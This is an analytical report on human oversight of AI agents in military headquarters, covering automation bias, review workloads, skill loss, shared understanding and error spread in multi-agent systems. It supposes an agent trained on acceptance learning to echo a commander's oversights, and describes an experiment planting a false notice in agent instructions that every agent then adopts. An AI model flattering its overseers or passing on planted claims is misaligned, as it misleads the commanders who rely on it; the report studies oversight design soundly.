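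The harm seemed most likely when automation helped people select an action, rather than only analyse information. A C2 agent that proposes which unit to move is already helping to select an action, even if an officer approves every move. Keeping a human in the loop therefore doesn't guarantee that she will be ready to take over.

The experiments behind these averages disagree widely. Only about half measured how well people recovered from a failure, and the results for recovery and awareness were only just statistically significant. In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, the correlation between automation and situation awareness was −0.84. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which used a different control task, it was +0.60, so people understood the situation better with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments like these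 can predict performance in complex workplaces, because the behaviour of such systems emerges from many interactions. A headquarters is a complex workplace. The experiments give good reason to worry about monitoring, but they are not a sound basis for calculating how many minutes a duty officer will need.

Nor do they show that less automation is better overall, because the gains in routine work may outweigh an occasional slow recovery.

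Leaving people something active to do seems to help. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets while pilots controlled weapon release. These pilots responded faster to a monitoring task than pilots under full automation. But repeatedly clicking "approve" may not keep an officer involved in the way that releasing a weapon does a pilot. A pilot with one target also has a much simpler situation to follow than a staff with dozens of units.

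People supervising an automated system can also get absorbed in other work. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, found that drivers in automated cars lost situation awareness when they did something else while the car drove. A driver can sometimes look up and see the hazard, but a duty officer who has spent half an hour writing a report has to work out what has happened from messages and a map.

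More recent studies have looked at people who remotely supervise several vehicles or robots, which is closer to an officer supervising several agents. Richard and colleagues conclude from these studies that the time available to intervene is consistently one of the best predictors of a successful takeover, and often matters more than experience. If that holds in a headquarters, a commander can't make up for having only two minutes to intervene by putting her best officer on watch. Richard and colleagues don't say how much time is enough, and a figure would be hard to apply to a headquarters, because a vehicle leaving its route is much easier to see on a display than a misread intent.

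Early research on agents that write software or browse the web involves technology even closer to that of military AI agents, though the setting is different. It suggests that people can't inspect everything an agent does as it happens, so they check selectively, using rules of thumb and their expectations of where problems will occur. Officers would probably check military agents the same way.

### Do people accept wrong advice?

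An officer who has time to intervene may still defer to the agent because of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated recommendations without enough checking. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from software. Air defence has examples of both. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The units involved had an established practice of relying on the automated settings. According to one account, the Aegis combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

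*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

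People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after its advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. But changing an answer is only a mistake if the advice is wrong, so these rates measure how much people relied on AI, whether or not they were right to. Better evidence comes from participants who had done poorly in the practice rounds. When an algorithm's advice led these people to switch from a wrong answer to the right one, or the reverse, about half of those with the least AI background ended up right, compared with nearly 70% of those with the most.

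Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier experiment who had attended university. Across all the easier rounds, including those in which the AI was right, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and the comparison group in 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed its advice an estimated 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as skill and knowledge of AI.

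Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time. This figure seems to include people who already had the right answer and kept it, so it isn't clear evidence of widespread distrust. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, we would expect about 524 rounds with AI advice. The analysis includes 516, so it can't have left out many rounds where the cadet and the software agreed. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the measure doesn't separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

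The more encouraging result concerns calibrated reliance, which means relying on a system as much as its actual performance warrants. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told that the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% of the time when told that it was still being tested. It made little difference to them whether the adviser was a human or an AI. The public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

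This comparison does not show that military training prevents automation bias. The cadets were better at the task before they received any advice, scoring 77% in practice against the public's 52%. They also took the test in 2025, three years after the public, and AI had become much more familiar by then. The design may also make people look more independent than they would be in a headquarters, because participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. An officer reviewing an agent's proposal usually sees the proposal first. The Army War College players who accepted an unworkable plan had asked the software for a solution as soon as the rules let them.

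The experiments closest to real command decisions used a detailed copy of an AI targeting system. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the researchers' summary. In two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, they found strong algorithm aversion rather than the automation bias that many people fear, especially where a strike could cause heavy collateral damage. Features that explained the recommendations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. Rejecting a recommendation when the potential collateral damage is heavy may be good judgement, so the results are hard to interpret without knowing how often the software was right. The results also don't show how the same people would behave after months of seeing the system make correct recommendations.

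Studies of officers senior enough to run a headquarters have mostly been surveys. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges what affects their trust in AI for strategic decisions. Their answers are useful for designing a system that officers would accept, but people don't always act on their stated views when they are tired and under attack.

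Taken together, the experiments don't support the idea that soldiers simply obey machines. People probably make both kinds of mistake, and which kind is more common probably depends on the stakes, the system's record and how much time they have to think.

### When proposals arrive faster than people can check them

A headquarters often lacks time to think. Suppose an agent makes 40 proposals an hour and a proper review takes three minutes. Reviewing them all takes 120 minutes of work per hour, which occupies two officers full-time. If 5% of the proposals are wrong, two wrong proposals arrive each hour. If the officers catch 60% of those, they approve an average of 0.8 wrong proposals an hour, or nearly ten over a twelve-hour shift.

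Even this assumes that proposals arrive evenly. If 50 arrive in one hour, the extra ten need half an hour of review time and have to wait for a quieter spell. Officers can't use an earlier quiet spell to get ahead, because the proposals don't exist yet. With irregular arrivals and two officers working at full capacity, the queue would tend to keep growing. With a third officer, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of just over a minute, if arrivals are random and some reviews take much longer than others.

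Now suppose the tempo doubles to 80 proposals an hour and there are still two officers. Four wrong proposals arrive each hour, and the headquarters has several unattractive choices:

- The officers keep reviewing carefully and everything else waits for approval. The backlog grows by 40 an hour. After three hours, a new proposal has 120 ahead of it and will wait another three hours, by which time the situation it addressed has probably changed.
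- The officers review 40 and the rest go ahead unless someone objects. The reviewed half lets through 0.8 errors an hour and the other half lets through two, for a total of 2.8.
- The officers spend 90 seconds on each proposal. If they still caught 60% of the errors, 1.6 would get through. But if the shorter review cut the catch rate to 30%, 2.8 would get through, the same as if they had ignored half the proposals.

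So doubling the tempo can more than triple the number of uncaught mistakes, even if the agent's error rate stays the same. The catch rates are invented, and a headquarters would have to measure its own. Richard and colleagues point out that the number of items each officer monitors depends on how fast the system produces them, not on how many officers there are, and that officers have the least time to intervene when operations are busiest. An exercise at a comfortable tempo would therefore make human oversight look more effective than it will be in battle.

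The pressure to keep staffs small makes this worse. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq campaign.

### Why a high approval rate is ambiguous

A commander might use the approval rate to judge how well the arrangement works. In the example with 40 proposals an hour, the officers reject 1.2 an hour and approve the rest, a rate of 97%. The table shows that very different agents and reviewers would produce the same rate, assuming that nobody rejects a good proposal.

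| Proposals that are wrong | Errors that reviewers catch | Approval rate | Errors approved per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | All | 97% | 0 |
| 5% | 60% | 97% | 0.8 |
| 10% | 30% | 97% | 2.8 |

A rise in the approval rate is just as ambiguous, because the agent may have improved or operators may have started approving its recommendations out of habit. Richard and colleagues therefore want staffs to record when operators reject a recommendation and why.

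Recording why officers reject an agent's proposals lets somebody check the reasons later. If an officer rejected a route because a bridge was down, the staff can find out whether it was. If officers cite old position reports in most rejections, the technicians know what to fix. The timing of rejections is also useful. Suppose officers reject 5% of proposals on quiet nights and 1% on busy ones. The agent's proposals are unlikely to be better on busy nights, so the officers have probably stopped checking them closely.

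But a record of rejections doesn't include the errors that everyone missed. To find those, someone with more time has to re-examine a sample of approved proposals. In the middle row of the table, about 2% of approvals are wrong, so a sample of 50 would contain one wrong approval on average, and a sample of several hundred would give a rough estimate of the error rate. This review can wait until after the shift, so it is much easier to staff than a third reviewer at 0300.

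### Losing the skill to take over

The problem discussed so far is that an experienced officer can be temporarily out of touch with events. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, describe a problem that develops more slowly. It concerns what the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation quickly. This ability depends partly on talent, but commanders develop it through education, experience and repeated practice in making their own judgements. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that if an agent makes or frames most of those judgements, officers will get too little practice to develop the ability or keep it.

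They add that the widespread use of similar models reduces the variety of views in a headquarters, which makes it less likely that somebody will recognise deception or surprise. For the same reason, an officer who doubts her agent gains little by asking a second one built on the same model.

The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, calls this danger "cognitive debt" in an article about an imagined agent called Niner+. The agent trains with a battlegroup commander for years and learns her habits and weaknesses. If it then fails in combat, she may have lost the skills she needs, much as soldiers who rely on satellite navigation can forget how to use a map and compass. If she is killed, her successor has to decide whether to keep an agent that knows the battlegroup better than he does. If he keeps it and defers to it, the agent is effectively in command. He may never feel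 able to take back a decision, even though he formally could.

These arguments are untested, because nobody has followed officers through several years of working with agents and compared their judgement with that of officers who worked without them. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60% to 80% of the time even when these were clearly wrong. That is far above the 8% to 18% in the aircraft experiments and hard to reconcile with the Israeli results, so it can't be a general rate for military users.

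The basic mechanism still seems sound, because people lose skills they don't practise. The problem is probably more serious for junior officers than for the commander. A colonel with twenty years' experience may be slow at 0200 but recover within half an hour, while a lieutenant who has never planned a convoy without an agent would struggle even with the whole night available. But an agent could give officers more practice than they get now. In the scenario imagined in The Cove's article, Niner+ plays the enemy and exposes flaws in the commander's plans, which she could otherwise experience only in an occasional exercise. The effect of agents on judgement may depend mostly on whether officers think for themselves before they see the answer.

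### What might keep officers ready

**Training.** Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want academies to make officers explain their reasoning in writing, challenge one another's conclusions and practise with analogue methods in case the software fails. The cadets' results are consistent with a benefit from training but don't prove one. The most direct preparation would be to switch the agent off without warning in exercises and time how long the staff takes to regain control. These exercises would also show whether the planned staff is large enough to run a battle without the agent.

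**Planted errors.** A headquarters could mix some deliberately wrong proposals in with the real ones and use software to cancel any planted ones that an officer approves. If officers caught 60 of 100, their true catch rate would probably be between 50% and 70%. If the planted errors resembled real ones, this would be enough to tell which row of the approval table the officers were in. Some evidence suggests that planted errors could also keep officers alert, because they make a good agent look a little less reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. However, planted errors take up review time, and too many could teach officers to reject good proposals.

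**Rotation.** Officers could alternate between reviewing the agent's proposals and making some of the decisions themselves. The evidence that this would help is indirect. If passivity causes much of the loss of awareness, as Endsley and Kiris thought, an hour of active routing should help an officer understand the convoys she reviews in the next hour. But each change of role takes time, because the incoming officer has to build up her own understanding of the situation, including anything the agent has inferred without labelling it as an inference.

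**Fewer, better-chosen alerts.** Richard and colleagues argue that oversight works only if the system shows clearly when the risk is high and gives people an amount of review they can handle. In the example with 80 proposals an hour, suppose software picks out the 20 most doubtful, including three of the four errors. The two officers then have six minutes for each. If the extra time lets them catch 80% of the errors they see, 1.6 errors an hour get through instead of 2.8, with no additional staff.

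It depends entirely on choosing the right 20. If the software chose no better than chance, the 20 would contain one error on average, and 3.2 errors would get through. An officer who expects to be alerted may also ignore whatever the system doesn't flag. The Israeli experiments suggest that explanations could help her judge the alerts she sees. But Richard and colleagues found that explanations can also increase over-reliance, particularly when they are demanding to read or merely make a recommendation sound plausible. It is probably safest to choose the 20 by the consequences of a mistake and by facts that ordinary software can check, as in the design of a hand-off, rather than by the agent's own confidence.

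## When do a commander and AI agents understand a situation in the same way?

An officer can judge an agent's proposals faster if she knows how the agent interprets the situation, and faster still if she interprets it the same way. Writers on military AI call this shared interpretation convergence, coherence or synchronisation, but they don't all mean the same thing by these terms.

Suppose a brigade is about to cross a river, and a drone films enemy trucks leaving a village on the far bank. The commander and her agent could converge in four ways:

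- They have the same data if both have the video.
- They share an interpretation if both think the enemy is withdrawing, rather than making room for artillery.
- They share an expectation if both think the village will be empty by dawn.
- They share a purpose if both would rather wait for the bridging equipment than cross quickly without it.

A commander and an agent can agree in any one of these ways without agreeing in the others. They might both expect a village to be empty but for different reasons, and the difference would show only when enemy guns arrived there. They might also agree on every fact and forecast while the agent puts more weight on speed than the commander does.

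A commander and an AI agent may not even have the same data. The agent chooses which sources to query, so it may not have retrieved a report that is in a database both can search.

### Situation awareness in a team

IEEE's *Situational Awareness* traces the standard definition of situation awareness to a 1995 paper by Endsley. The definition has three levels, which are perception, comprehension and projection. In the example, these are seeing the trucks, deciding why they are leaving and forecasting what the village will look like at dawn. The levels correspond to data, interpretation and expectation. Purpose isn't a separate level, although a person's goals affect which facts matter to her.

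Mistakes at one level can cause mistakes at another. Saner et al. (2009) give the example of a person who fails to monitor some data and so has an incomplete mental model of the situation. When a commander and an agent disagree about the enemy's next move, the easiest check is therefore whether both have seen the same reports.

A team's shared awareness depends on the awareness of its members, but Saner et al. add that members often don't all need the same information. CNA, a US research organisation, describes shared awareness as the overlap in awareness that the mission requires. For example, an agent may track the fuel in 300 vehicles, while the commander needs to know only that one battalion can't reach the river.

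A rival theory, distributed situation awareness, holds that team members need compatible views rather than identical ones. Sorensen found in *Distributed Situation Awareness* that more effective teams communicated a great deal, and in a different pattern from less effective teams. This suggests looking at how information moves between people as well as what each of them knows, though it doesn't show that sending more messages would improve a weak team.

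### Shared mental models

A mental model is a person's working idea of how something behaves. Researchers have argued since the early 1990s that teams coordinate better when their members have compatible models of the task and of one another. In a river crossing, the task model includes how long a bridge takes to build, and the team model includes who checks its load limit and how reliable that person's estimates usually are. Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas, at a US Navy training centre, used shared mental models to explain how a team develops awareness of a changing situation.

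Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, apply this research to AI agents. They use "understands" only as shorthand for the representations an agent keeps and the actions it produces. This is a sensible rule for a headquarters too, because an officer can inspect an agent's records and watch what it does without settling whether it has a mind.

On that basis, the task model carries over fairly well. An agent can store bridge capacities and march times, and an officer can test it on them. The team model is harder to carry over because officers learn from experience where an agent tends to fail, but the agent may have no comparable record of them. It might treat an estimate from an exhausted lieutenant exactly like one from a rested engineer.

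Lindley and colleagues at Microsoft studied two small research teams' own use of agents. One team had an agent ask structured questions before it started work, and three team members each answered one question differently. This was useful because they discovered the disagreement before anyone had acted on it. A military staff could do the same by having an agent ask the commander, the operations officer and the engineer separately whether "the crossing" includes a nearby ford.

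The teams also had trouble keeping agents up to date. People reached agreement by talking, but much of the discussion never reached the agent. In the researchers' own project, the written goals often stayed the same after their thinking had changed, and the agents consulted the written goals first. A headquarters could easily have this problem if a commander changes her mind during a briefing and nobody updates the statement of intent that the agent uses. The three cases are small and none is military, so they are more useful as warnings than as evidence of how often such problems occur.

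Giving an agent more background may not help. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which context files made agents more expensive to run without generally making them more successful.

### Common ground

Common ground is the knowledge and assumptions that people in a conversation share and know they share. People build it by checking what the other person means. One says "the bridge", the other asks "the railway bridge?", and after the answer both know which bridge "the bridge" refers to. They stop checking when they understand each other well enough for their purpose.

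In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested whether a person and a language model come to understand a situation in the same way. They paired each of 40 people with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One partner saw a pattern of four pieces and described it by text, and the other had to rebuild it from 24 pieces, many of them similar. In half the pairs, the partner giving instructions could also see the other's progress. Each pair did a practice puzzle and then four more that reused the same pieces.

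Pairs with the shared view rebuilt significantly more patterns exactly, but accuracy didn't improve significantly over the four puzzles, with or without the view. In earlier experiments, human pairs without a shared view compensated by talking more. The pairs without the view in this study didn't, and they asked for clarification and corrected each other less often than the pairs who had it.

The message logs contain a possible explanation. When one person asked whether a move was right, the model replied that it couldn't see the board and went on to the next instruction. Another person told the model to rotate a piece it had just placed, then had to make the same correction in the next puzzle. People adapted to the model more than it adapted to them, with some starting to use the piece numbers its software needed.

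The experiment covers one model, which newer ones have replaced, and Poelitz and colleagues expect other models to behave differently. An agent with persistent memory might keep the correction. The puzzle also has one right answer, unlike most staff problems. Still, common ground seems to be the part of the research on human teams that applies least well to work with AI agents, because it depends on both partners noticing and repairing misunderstandings. Officers shouldn't assume that an agent will ask when an order is unclear, or that a correction made at 0200 will still hold after the change of watch.

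### What proponents want to bring together

Four recent proposals would bring commanders and agents closer together in different ways, and none of them reports a trial.

The most technical answer comes from Major General Dominique Luzeaux, a special adviser to NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Transformation. In *No Trust, No Command*, a paper in the library of the NATO Command and Control Centre of Excellence, he argues that multi-domain command should go beyond connecting systems and aim for semantic and cognitive coherence, so that different people and systems interpret data consistently. His design includes a layer of agreed vocabularies, translation between national data formats, and software that recognises when two reports describe the same unit.

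Suppose one army counts a tank as operational if it can drive, while its ally also requires a working gun. An agent that adds the two totals produces a number that fits neither army's definition. This layer could prevent that mistake by supplying agreed definitions, but they would not settle whether 40 operational tanks are enough to hold a bridge, which is a matter of judgement. Luzeaux says his architecture would allow forces to enforce and assess shared meaning. This is plausible for words but much less so for conclusions, and he doesn't explain how cognitive coherence would follow from semantic coherence.

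Luzeaux's ideas about missing data may be more useful. A road can look empty because no vehicles are on it, because a sensor has failed, because an enemy is jamming the signal or because an ally's rules prevent the ally from sharing what it sees. If the agent has a record that the sensor stopped transmitting at midnight but the commander sees only an empty road, they don't have the same data. Luzeaux wants the display to show how fresh and reliable each item is, and which decisions depend on doubtful items. As confidence falls, the system should require more human confirmation or fall back on mission command.

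*Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) argues that in campaigns to influence what people believe, opinion keeps changing while a headquarters deliberates. An assessment made at the start of a decision cycle may be out of date before anyone acts on it, and a headquarters that follows a slower, more careful process may miss the opportunity altogether. *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2* (2026) proposes that machines observe, orient and act at their own pace within limits that people set. A human would supervise the whole cycle and make the decision.

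This would keep the machines' picture current, but the commander's picture might not keep up. If an agent revises its assessment every minute and briefs her once an hour, her version will be about half an hour older on average. The proposal also gives machines much of the orienting, which is where interpretation happens. Murray and colleagues rightly insist that the decision stay human, but, as with an approval gate, the commander would make it using an interpretation that she had no part in forming. A display of what the agent has changed its mind about since she last looked would help her more than a faster stream of updates. (SYNTHComm deals with weighting her intent inside the agent rather than with keeping her informed.)

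Liikola and Blomvall (2025), in *Beyond Linear Planning*, focus mainly on humans and agents planning together. Writing from a Finnish perspective, they describe "convergence points" where agents and human planners come together in a decision-making structure that has no fixed hierarchy and keeps evolving. More concretely, they suggest a six-member planning group that includes two or three agents. The agents would take different roles, introduce unfamiliar points of view, and keep generating possible enemy actions, from the probable to the improbable.

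Liikola and Blomvall want the commander and agents to converge on a plan, but they value agents partly because agents might interpret the situation differently. Their example is Crimea in February 2014, when Russian special forces without insignia seized the parliament building. More than two weeks later, Western media still called such men gunmen or separatists. Liikola and Blomvall think agents might have recognised the operation sooner because institutional habits constrain them less. That is possible, but it is easy to say in hindsight, and language models learn from human writing, which includes the same doctrine and news reports. Liikola and Blomvall also warn that systems of many agents could become rigid in their reasoning.

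The fourth proposal relies on a shared history. Niner+, the imagined agent in The Cove's article, would use its years of working with one commander to check her draft intent against her superior's orders. It would also watch for oversights she tends to make, such as leaving a gap in the reconnaissance plan or advancing further than her supplies allow.

Knowing her habits this well would supply the missing team model. But to catch her oversights, the agent has to predict her choice and then assess it by some other standard. If its developers rewarded it for proposals that she accepts, it could learn to repeat her oversights instead. Her human staff could also lose influence. In the article's scenario, Niner+ disagrees with an intelligence officer whom the commander has known for only weeks, and she would probably side with the agent. She and the agent would then agree more with each other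 but less with the rest of the headquarters.

### Asking both sides the same questions

CNA noted around 2000 that no objective method for dealing with shared awareness was generally accepted. Human-factors researchers often freeze a simulation, hide the displays and question the participants. A headquarters could do this in an exercise and put the same questions to the commander and the agent separately. The questions could cover data ("Which bridges can carry a tank?"), interpretation ("Why did the trucks leave?"), expectation ("Where will the enemy's reserve be at 0600?") and purpose ("Would you give up the ford to save two hours?").

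Testers should block the agent's tools during the questions, because otherwise it could look up a fact that it hadn't been using. They should question a copy of the agent, so that the questions don't enter the working agent's memory. They should also ask each question several times. If the agent gives one explanation for the trucks in six runs and another in four, it has no settled interpretation for the commander to share.

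Suppose the testers ask ten questions in each of two headquarters, with these invented results:

| Result | Headquarters A | Headquarters B |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer, correct | 5 | 7 |
| Same answer, wrong | 4 | 0 |
| Different answers | 1 | 3 |
| Agreement | 90% | 70% |
| Accurate shared understanding | 50% | 70% |

In headquarters A, the commander and the agent agree on nine of the ten answers, but only five of those are correct. A staff that measured only agreement would prefer A, although B has the better understanding. Disagreement would also be the commander's only warning during a real operation. In A, she would check one question and miss four shared mistakes, whereas in B she would check all three questions that she or the agent had got wrong.

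Ten questions are too few for a firm conclusion. With five correct out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 80%. The questions also differ in importance, so a shared mistake about the only usable bridge could matter more than nine correct answers about fuel.

Agreement with the commander is a good measure of whether an agent understands her purpose, because her own answer is the standard. In an exercise, testers can check facts and interpretations independently, since the controllers know where the forces are and the officers playing the enemy know what they intend.

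Asking people whether they feel they share an understanding would be a poor way to measure whether they do. Liikola and Blomvall cite an emergency response experiment in which teams that included AI had better shared situation awareness than all-human teams and did their tasks more efficiently, but perceived less shared understanding.

### Comparing predictions and testing intent

Comparing predictions is less disruptive because nobody has to stop the exercise. The commander and the agent each give a probability that an event will happen. Each prediction's Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If both give an 80% chance to a dawn attack that never comes, their predictions match but each scores 0.64. If the agent had given 30%, it would have scored 0.09. A single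 event is weak evidence, but over several exercises the staff could track both how far apart the predictions are and whose are more accurate.

Researchers have tried to automate such comparisons. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2021 study that inferred mismatches between team members' mental models from their actions in simulated healthcare. The method needed a specified model of the task and of each member's behavior, which is much harder to produce for a battle. *Communication to Completion* (2025) introduces an "Alignment Factor", a number that represents the shared mental model of a group of language-model agents. A higher factor makes the simulated agents work more efficiently, so the link between alignment and performance seems partly built in. The factor doesn't measure whether an agent understands a commander.

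To test whether an agent understands the commander's purpose as she does, the staff can use invented situations like those she might put to it before a hand-off. Asking the agent only to restate her intent gives weak evidence. Language models paraphrase well, and Poelitz and colleagues warn that a model can match a partner's wording without any shared goal or plan. Asking the agent to apply the intent to a case is a better test if the commander writes down her own answer first and two possible readings of the intent would lead to different answers.

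Suppose a commander wants to keep a bridge open until her brigade has crossed, and the last battalion is running six hours late under heavy fire. If she mainly wants the whole brigade across, the troops defending the bridge should stay. If she mainly wants enough troops across to attack at dawn, the defenders could leave once those troops have crossed. An agent could paraphrase her intent perfectly and still choose wrongly. If the battalion arrived on time, both readings would lead to the same order, so that case would not show whether the agent had understood her.

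### How much difference to keep

An agent that understood every situation exactly as its commander does would be useless as a check on her judgement. Suppose she is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions. If the agent always gives the answer she would have given, her chance of being right is still 80% after consulting it. Now suppose the agent is also right 80% of the time but makes its mistakes independently of hers. They will agree on 68% of questions, and their shared answer will be right about 94% of the time. They will disagree on the other 32%, and she will know to look at those again. Such independence is hard to achieve, especially where both rely on the same reports.

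Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from cybernetics, states that whatever regulates a system needs at least as much internal variety as the system itself. In *Cognitive Superiority*, Norlander (2026) uses the law to argue that forces coordinated according to fixed models will fail when the situation no longer fits those models. The same reasoning supports keeping some variety between a commander and an agent, because an agent that has learned only to think like its commander does little to widen the range of situations the two can handle. This is more an analogy than a proof, because nobody can count the variety of a battle.

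The opposing argument is that people and machines can't act together without some shared understanding. If the commander expects the artillery to stop firing at 0600 but the agent has told the gunners 0610, their own artillery could kill the soldiers who advance at 0600. Different views also don't automatically lead to better decisions. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis in which humans and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, particularly at making decisions. To benefit from a disagreement, a commander needs some way to tell who is more likely to be right.

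Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different things. A commander and an agent need to agree on definitions, times, boundaries and purpose. They can safely differ about why the trucks left the village, at least until the commander has to decide whether to cross. Lindley and colleagues similarly argue that members of teams in general can disagree and still coordinate, provided they understand their differences well enough.

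Good human staffs argue before a decision and carry it out together afterwards. To work this way with an agent, the commander would have it record its assessment before it sees hers. If she then decides that the trucks left the village because the enemy is withdrawing, the agent plans the crossing on that basis. It also keeps a record of its own view, that the trucks were making room for artillery, and of what would confirm it. If a radar later detects guns in the village, the agent should alert her and ask whether to go ahead with the crossing.

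## What goes wrong when a staff treats agents' outputs as its shared picture?

Keeping an agent's view on record, as in the example of the trucks, helps only while the staff treats it as one opinion among several. Every section uses the display where the agents' output appears, so officers can easily believe they have all checked it when each of them only assumed that someone else had. The headquarters cases below are invented. The evidence on how errors spread between agents comes from experiments, almost all on civilian tasks.

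### A picture that looks complete

In one of Richard and colleagues' cases, an agent maintains the common operating picture at sea using ship radar, aircraft, underwater sensors and allied reports. It looks for gaps and queries whichever source seems likely to fill them, so it also judges whether the picture is complete.

Suppose an agent measures completeness as the share of known vessels whose position is less than half an hour old. It has fresh positions for 38 of 40 vessels, or 95%. If ten more vessels are in the area and none of the sensors it queried has detected them, the true share is 38 of 50, or 76%. The agent can't report the lower figure because it has no record of the ten. Its next queries may also miss them, since it will look for the vessels on its list and ignore a bay where it expects nothing.

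An empty bay on the display, like an empty road, may be an area that nobody has searched. Ordinary software could show when each area was last searched and by what kind of sensor. Officers could also reserve a tenth of the sensors' time for a search pattern that the agent can't change, though the agent might have put that time to better use. Luzeaux argues that a display that still looks complete after important sources have failed is more dangerous than one that visibly degrades.

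### Guesses that pass for sightings at the change of watch

At 2200, a ship's radar picks up a vessel moving at 12 knots and then loses it. The agent infers from the vessel's course and speed that it is a fishing boat, and enters it as one. The officer who takes over at midnight sees the entry beside those for fishing boats that a helicopter crew identified by eye. By 0200, nobody has identified the vessel by eye, and at the same speed it could be up to 48 nautical miles from its last known position.

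A tired officer handing over the watch might also forget to mention that an entry was a guess, but his relief could ask him how he knew. An unmarked guess can also mislead the agent that made it. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how agents store unverified claims and later reuse them as premises. If the agent moves the patrol aircraft at 0300 because it believes the area contains only fishing boats, it is relying partly on its own guess from five hours earlier.

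Clearing the agent's memory at each change of watch would remove the guess, but it would also remove the continuity that the system exists to provide. Richard and colleagues add that current practice wouldn't prompt a new test, because the software's version hasn't changed. Luzeaux wants confidence in an entry to fall as the entry ages, especially for things that move. The fishing boat would then at least fade from the display, but an old sighting and an old guess would fade in the same way unless the system also marked each entry as one or the other.

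### An error that gathers support

A patrol reports that a bridge is "possibly damaged". An intelligence agent summarises this as "damaged". A logistics agent reads the summary and routes supplies round the bridge. A planning agent then tells the commander that intelligence considers the bridge damaged and that logistics has stopped using it. Both apparent confirmations come from the same patrol report, which said only that damage was possible.

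Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, measured how far a single error can spread among AI agents. They planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions, then counted how many agents repeated it or relied on it. In five of the six widely used multi-agent frameworks they tested, every agent ended up using the false notice, and assigning one agent to review the work didn't reliably stop it from spreading.

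How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In two of the frameworks, a central agent assigns work to the others, much as an orchestrator does. An error that began with the central agent spread to the whole group. When it began with a worker, the rate of spread was only 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other. So a headquarters with limited time for checking should probably start with what its orchestrator reads and writes.

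Xie and colleagues' mathematical model treats every neighbouring agent that holds the error as a separate chance to pass it on, which helps to explain why repetition is so effective. In groups where all the agents write to one another, the best fit to the results was a 37% chance per round that an agent adopts the error from one such neighbour. With three such neighbours, the chance rises to 75%, although the three messages contain no more evidence than one. The agents also rarely corrected themselves. Across all the arrangements, the fitted rate at which they dropped the error was at most 2.5% a round.

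This was a severe test because the error was in the models' instructions, which developers train them to follow. In a further experiment, on data analysis, mathematics and general-knowledge questions, the researchers put a bare false claim into an ordinary message. The claim reached the final result in under 12% of runs for most combinations of framework and task, but far more often when the wording made it seem authoritative. None of the tasks was military. Headquarters messages usually carry authority, so the lower figure may not apply to them.

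### Three sound plans that don't fit together

Suppose a brigade is about to cross a river, and an orchestrator assigns supply, strikes and intelligence collection to separate subagents. Each returns a plan that works if its own assumptions hold.

| Subagent | Crossing time it assumes | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | 0400 | Ammunition trucks reach the far bank at 0500 |
| Strike | 0600 | Artillery fires on the far bank until 0530 |
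| Collection | 0800 | Drones watch another sector until 0700 |

The trucks would arrive half an hour before their own side's artillery stopped firing at the far bank, and no drone would be overhead to show what was happening. The orchestrator may miss the conflict if it receives plain-language summaries, because "ammunition will follow the assault" and "artillery will prepare the crossing" sound compatible.

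The subagents could instead return times, places and units in fixed fields, which ordinary software would compare. This would catch the conflict over the crossing time, but only because somebody had thought to include a field for it. If the supply plan relied on a road that the artillery was going to crater, the software might find nothing to compare. Similarly, Richard and colleagues point out that checks on messages between agents can catch malformed or out-of-range content but not well-formed content that is wrong.

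### Two staffs with different plans

Two neighbouring divisions could give the same planning software the same reports and intent, yet one could get a plan to destroy the bridge on their boundary while the other gets a plan to counter-attack across it. Small differences between runs add up over a long plan. If two runs had a 95% chance of making the same choice at each step, independently of the other steps, they would match on every step of a 20-step plan only 36% of the time.

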